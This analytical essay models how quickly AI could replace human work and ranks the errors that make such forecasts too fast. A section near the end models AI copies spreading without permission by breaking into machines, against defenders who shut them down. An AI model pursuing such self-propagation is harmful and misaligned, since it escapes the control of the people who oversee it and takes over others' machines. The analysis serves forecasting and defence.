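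Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy held up better. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds none. A model in which AI replaces people within months of becoming capable would have been wrong about this, even if it had got benchmark scores and revenue right. A slower model could have predicted this correctly and still be wrong about the next few years, because AI's share of work, while small, can double several times before it shows up in national statistics.

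## How large is each error when all are corrected together?

Correcting all four choices raises the predicted replacement time from 13 hours to about 15 years, in an example where AI takes over the work of a constant human workforce. Most of the increase comes from the limit on hardware. The size of the other corrections depends on whether the modeller has already included that limit. For example, accounting for coordination losses adds 13 hours without the hardware limit and six years with it.

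### The combined calculation

To go from 1% to 99% of the work, AI again needs 9,801-fold growth in output, a rise of 9.19 in its logarithm. Let r be the growth rate of the number of copies, λ the returns to parallel work, and q the factor by which the modeller overstates each copy's productivity. Then

replacement time = (9.19 + ln q) ÷ (λ × r).

With free hardware and a copying time of one hour, r is ln 2, or 0.69, per hour. Li estimates that capacity to run agents recently grew 4.6-fold a year. If hardware keeps growing at that rate and copies can multiply only as fast as hardware does, r is ln 4.6, or 1.53, per year.

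The factor q corrects for misleading benchmarks. If high scores lead a modeller to think each copy does ten times as much work as it really does, q is 10. AI then starts from a tenth of the assumed output and has to grow by a further factor of ten.

| Other corrections | Formula | Free hardware, one-hour copying | Hardware grows 4.6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.19 ÷ r | 13 hours | 6.0 years |
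| Each copy does a tenth of the assumed work | (9.19 + 2.30) ÷ r | 17 hours | 7.5 years |
| λ = 0.5 | 9.19 ÷ (0.5 × r) | 27 hours | 12.0 years |
| Both | (9.19 + 2.30) ÷ (0.5 × r) | 33 hours | 15.1 years |

Ignoring coordination alone takes 7.5 years off the fully corrected forecast, and ignoring the productivity error alone takes off 3.0. Correcting the productivity error adds only 1.5 years when λ is 1. At λ = 0.5, AI's output grows half as fast, so it needs twice as long to make up the same shortfall. A modeller who instead starts from the 13-hour forecast and changes one input at a time will conclude that only hardware matters, because the other corrections add a few hours each.

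The hardware growth rate is uncertain. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the fully corrected time is 25 years. Feedback from AI research could shorten the time. If hardware grew 4.6-fold a year and more efficient models also doubled the number of copies per chip each year, the fully corrected time would fall from 15.1 years to 10.4.

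The 15-year figure measures the size of the errors and is not a realistic forecast. At λ = 0.5, a single team needs 9.6 billion times as many copies as it started with. If AI hardware draws 10 gigawatts today and each copy keeps using the same power, the team would need about 550 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Either companies would split the work among smaller teams long before that, or AI would never reach 99%.

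### Why multiplying the errors gives the wrong answer

A modeller might instead list a correction factor for each error and multiply them. Using six-month generations instead of one-hour generations multiplies the replacement time by 4,383. Replacing free hardware with 4.6-fold annual growth multiplies it by about 4,000. Coordination at λ = 0.5 doubles it, and correcting a tenfold productivity error seems to multiply it by 10. Multiplying 13 hours by all four factors gives more than 500,000 years.

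The productivity error is a level error here, so correcting it adds three years to the fully corrected forecast instead of multiplying it by ten. Treating it as a rate error explains part of the excess, but most comes from counting the hardware limit twice. A population that doubles every six months grows fourfold a year, close to the 4.6-fold growth of hardware. If copies take six months to double because they have to wait for chips, the long generation and the slow hardware growth both reflect that wait.

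When several limits apply at once, the slowest one sets the growth rate. Hardware that grows 4.6-fold a year doubles about every 5.5 months, so combining it with six-month doublings gives a replacement time of 6.6 years, the same as six-month doublings alone. Adding the two doubling times together is a less obvious version of the same mistake. It would give a doubling time of 11.5 months and a replacement time of 12.7 years.

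Copying time hardly matters once hardware limits growth. Each new machine starts work one copying time after it arrives, so the whole curve shifts later by that amount. Even a copying time of one week delays the 99% mark by only a week. In the 13-hour forecast, an error in copying time changed the growth rate itself.

Coordination losses are also easy to count twice. If a company tests its copies in teams of 100, it may find that they do only a tenth of the work their test scores suggest. At λ = 0.5, 100 copies do the work of ten, so coordination alone can explain the whole shortfall. A modeller who sets λ to 0.5 and also applies the tenfold productivity correction would count the same loss twice.

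In other cases, correcting one error increases the effect of correcting another. Suppose hardware grows 4.6-fold a year for two more years and 2.5-fold a year after that. This slowdown adds 2.7 years to the replacement time if the modeller makes no other corrections. It adds 8.7 years if the modeller also sets λ = 0.5 and corrects the tenfold productivity error, because much more of the growth then has to happen after the slowdown.

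Low productivity can also slow hardware growth. If disappointing results led investors to buy fewer chips, and growth fell from 4.6-fold to 2.5-fold a year, the replacement time at λ = 1 would rise from 7.5 to 12.5 years. The same tenfold error would then affect the growth rate as well as the level.

### Varying the inputs together

Testing inputs one at a time can be misleading because the effect of each depends on the others. Lo and Zhao provide an example, although it concerns AI behaviour rather than the speed of replacement. They drew 400,000 random combinations of inputs and asked how often natural selection would favour enough helpful AI behaviour for people to survive. It did so in 2.4% of the combinations. Relaxing any one of four assumptions raised this to between 5.5% and 20.1%, while relaxing all four raised it to 99.7%.

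This kind of sensitivity analysis gives each input a range, repeatedly draws values for all the inputs at once, and measures how much of the variation in the result each input explains. Suppose hardware grows between 2.5-fold and 4.6-fold a year, λ is between 0.3 and 1, and q is between 1 and 10. If the draws are independent and spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the median replacement time is about 16 years, and nine in ten results fall between about 9 and 30 years.

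On a logarithmic scale, λ explains 82% of the variance in this example, hardware growth 15% and the productivity error 3%. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges as well as the formula. If better evidence showed that λ is at least 0.8, hardware growth would explain 72%. Varying the copying time between a minute and a week would make no visible difference.

In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), METR changed each input in turn while drawing the others at random. The date when AI does 99% of AI research also depended mostly on two inputs: how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how fast automation proceeds.

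Random draws do not prevent double counting unless the model also represents the links between inputs. For example, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses six independently drawn inputs to calculate two ratios that help determine whether AI progress accelerates. One ratio is based on efficiency improvements and the other on capability improvements, but both are divided by the growth of research inputs, so a draw with slow growth in research inputs raises both. Drawing the two ratios separately would produce combinations that the model rules out.

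In a replacement model, the delivery time for chips corresponds to that shared denominator. A modeller should draw it once and use that value to calculate both the generation time and hardware growth. If the modeller draws those two separately, some combinations will pair a long generation time with slow hardware growth and include the same delay twice.

Sometimes the overlap is hard to measure, and a modeller has to allow for it by judgement. Davidson and Houlden added up the gains from several ways AI could learn more efficiently than people do, such as better data and better learning algorithms, and got a total of 4 to 14 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). They lowered the upper end to 10, partly because they might have counted some gains twice.

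### A company that swaps one model for another

When a company loads a new model onto machines that already run an old one, copying time and free compute are defensible assumptions, as long as the new model needs no more hardware per copy. Coordination losses cancel out if both models work in the same kinds of team and lose the same fraction of their output. The company may switch because the new model leads on benchmarks, but that lead does not determine how fast it switches.

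The company's decision and the checks it makes along the way limit the speed of replacement. Suppose it converts 2% of its machines at a time and watches each batch for an hour before starting the next. Going from 1% to 99% then takes 49 hours. The new model's share rises in a straight line instead of an S-curve, because the batch size does not depend on how many machines already run the new model.

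The corrections in the combined calculation would make this forecast less accurate. Applying 4.6-fold hardware growth to the swap would give a forecast of six years, about a thousand times too long. Treating a ten-point benchmark lead as s = 0.1 per six-month product cycle would give a forecast of 46 years.

A larger new model needs more hardware to run the same number of copies. If each copy needs three times as much hardware, and hardware grows 4.6-fold a year, the company needs 8.6 months to get back to the original number of copies. It may not need that many copies, since a better model can do more work per copy.

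A forecast of the date also has to include the months of training before the swap, so the 49 hours may be a very small part of the wait for the next model.

### Employers who replace workers

Before AI can take over people's jobs, employers need more hardware and have to reorganise their work, so copying time is too short to use as the generation time. Growth needs no new hardware only during an initial jump, when a developer switches existing machines to running copies. Studies of software output show why a benchmark lead is a poor guide to growth. Ignoring coordination is reasonable for separate tasks such as answering customers, but not for one project whose team keeps growing.

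The combined calculation applies most directly to the early period, when hardware limits the speed. With λ = 1 and accurate productivity estimates, it gives 6.0 years. If copies work in teams of 100 with λ = 0.5 inside each team, that adds 1.5 years. If each copy also does a tenth of the assumed work for unrelated reasons, that adds another 1.5 years, for a total of 9.0.

Some level errors make predicted replacement too late, so they partly offset the others. Li and Bye derive their figure of 8 billion full-time workers for DeepSeek V4 Pro from about 1.9 billion agents running day and night, so each agent works the hours of 4.2 employees. Suppose a modeller counts each agent as one employee but overstates its hourly productivity tenfold. Together, the two errors overstate the agents' output 2.4-fold. Correcting both delays predicted replacement by about seven months, whereas correcting only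 the productivity error would delay it by about a year and a half.

If hardware becomes plentiful, the speed depends on how fast employers adopt AI. Past substitutions have varied very widely in speed. At the pace found in Fisher and Pry's study, detergent would take less than 21 years to go from 1% to 99% of its market, and margarine would take more than a century. At the company that He and colleagues studied, where management pushed for adoption, AI-written code was on course to go from 1% to 99% in about 14 months.

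If AI's share of the work rose at detergent's pace, the hardware would have to grow by only about 55% a year, so the hardware limit would not affect the result. A measured adoption rate for that share already includes the effects of hardware, productivity and coordination, so a modeller who uses one should not correct for them separately.

### AI systems that reproduce without human direction

Zero is a defensible price for the compute of an AI that spreads to machines without permission, but the AI still has to find usable machines, break into them and keep control. Let each copy take over a machines a day while usable machines are plentiful, let defenders shut down a fraction b of the copies each day, and let M be the number of copies that all the usable machines could run. The number of copies, N, then changes each day by

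aN(1 − N/M) − bN.

Epidemiologists use the same equation for infections that people can catch again after they recover. While copies are rare, their growth rate is a − b. If a is larger than b, their number settles at M(1 − b/a).

Suppose each copy takes over one machine every five days, so a is 0.2, and nobody shuts any copies down. The population takes 46 days to grow from 1% to 99% of its ceiling, compared with 13 hours if copies double every hour. If defenders shut down 10% of the copies each day, this growth takes 92 days and the ceiling is half as high. If they shut down 20% each day, the population does not grow.

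Copying time would be a defensible generation time only if the AI already had access to many idle machines. Otherwise, a copy has to take over each new machine, which takes five days in the example, and the hour of copying adds less than 1% to that. Even with idle machines, fast growth ends when the usable machines run out. If a tenth of the world's AI hardware were vulnerable and defenders kept half of that clear, the AI would hold 5% of the hardware, however fast it had spread.

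A benchmark lead affects the replacement time only if it changes the takeover or shutdown rate, but the effect can then be large. Suppose a modeller uses a test of hacking skill to set the takeover rate, a, at 0.2 when the true value is 0.16. If the shutdown rate, b, is 0.1, correcting a lowers the growth rate from 0.10 to 0.06 a day and raises the replacement time from 92 days to 153. The correction reduces a by only a fifth but the growth rate by two fifths, because the growth rate is a minus b.

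A model can reasonably ignore coordination if copies spread separately, but copies with the same weights still share weaknesses. If a new security patch removed all but one copy in a thousand, a population growing at 0.1 a day would need 69 days to recover. Defenders could stop long-term growth by repeating such a clean-up at least every 69 days.

An AI could also earn money and rent machines by the hour instead of buying hardware, so it could grow faster than the reinvestment formula allows. Its growth would then depend on finding customers and on how much spare capacity cloud companies were willing to rent to it.

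### Which errors are largest

The table covers only errors that make replacement look too fast. Within each case, it ranks them by how many times longer replacement takes after the correction.

| Case and error | Before correction | After correction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model swap** | | | |
| 1. Ignoring that the new model needs three times as much compute | 49 hours | 8.6 months | Measured hardware growth, illustrative model size |
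| 2. Using copying time as the whole clock | 1 hour | 49 hours | Illustrative |
| **Employers replacing workers** | | | |
| 1. Assuming hourly copying on free hardware | 13 hours | 6.0 years | Measured growth over one year, then extrapolated |
| 2. Ignoring coordination in one growing team, λ = 0.5 | 6.0 years | 12.0 years | Illustrative |
| 3. Overstating productivity tenfold | 6.0 years | 7.5 years | Illustrative |
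| **Reproduction without human direction** | | | |
| 1. Using copying time as the generation time | 13 hours | 46 days | Illustrative |
| 2. Ignoring that defenders shut down copies | 46 days | 92 days | Illustrative |
| 3. Overstating the takeover rate by a quarter | 92 days | 153 days | Illustrative |

Hardware growth is the largest error in the employers' case, whichever measured rate is used. Correcting it turns 13 hours into years, a change thousands of times larger than the other two. The order of the other two, productivity and coordination, depends on λ. When λ is above about 0.8, correcting a tenfold productivity error adds more time than accounting for coordination does. If the copies work on separate tasks, coordination adds nothing.

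The compute error in the swap disappears if the new model is no larger than the old one. The ranking for unsupervised reproduction has the weakest support, because nobody has published measurements of takeover and shutdown rates for such a population. If defenders work twice as fast as in the table, the corrected replacement time is infinite, so shutdowns become the largest error instead of the second largest.
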